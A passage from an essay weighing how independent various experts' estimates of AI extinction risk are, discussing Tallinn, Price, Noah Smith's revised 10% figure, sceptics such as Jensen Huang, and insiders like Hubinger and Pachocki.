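Real warnings fall somewhere between these cases, since people who learn an argument from someone else may still check it. Tallinn says that he looks for bugs in an argument, as he would in a program, and believes it more if he finds none. His opinion therefore adds something to Yudkowsky's. But Tallinn also set out to lend his reputation to arguments that people were ignoring. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, had heard the case for AI risk many times but began to take it seriously only when he saw that Tallinn, a practical software man, believed it. Price's opinion is therefore only partly independent of Tallinn's.

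The economist Noah Smith's case shows how hard it can be to measure the blogs' influence. He used to put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and of civilisation collapsing at perhaps 1%. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he tells Shapira that he now puts the combined risk at about 10%. He still thinks Yudkowsky's arguments about a hostile superintelligence are plainly wrong, but he now fears that somebody will order a powerful, obedient AI to make and release a deadly virus.

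Smith's reasoning is different from the movement's, but his 10% estimate is less independent of it. He asked several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and argued with them until they reached 10%. He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10%. The models had learned from an internet full of the movement's arguments, and the forecasters had probably encountered them too. Smith and Hubinger both say 10%, but about different events and for different reasons, so their agreement means very little.

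The same test applies to people who aren't worried. Many of them repeat a few well-known sceptics, and some have money at stake, like Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for training AI. Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Insiders' warnings are most useful when they report something outsiders can't see. Hubinger's team tests unreleased models, and Pachocki has seen how fast OpenAI's systems are improving, so both know things about the speed of progress that no blog could have told them. But neither has observed a superintelligence, so they have to rely on arguments about whether one would turn against us, like everybody else. Turing and Wiener had reached parts of those arguments decades before the blogs began. This shows that the worry comes naturally to people who think hard about intelligent machines, but people can independently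 reach the same wrong conclusion, as they did for most of history when they watched the sky and concluded that the sun goes round the Earth.
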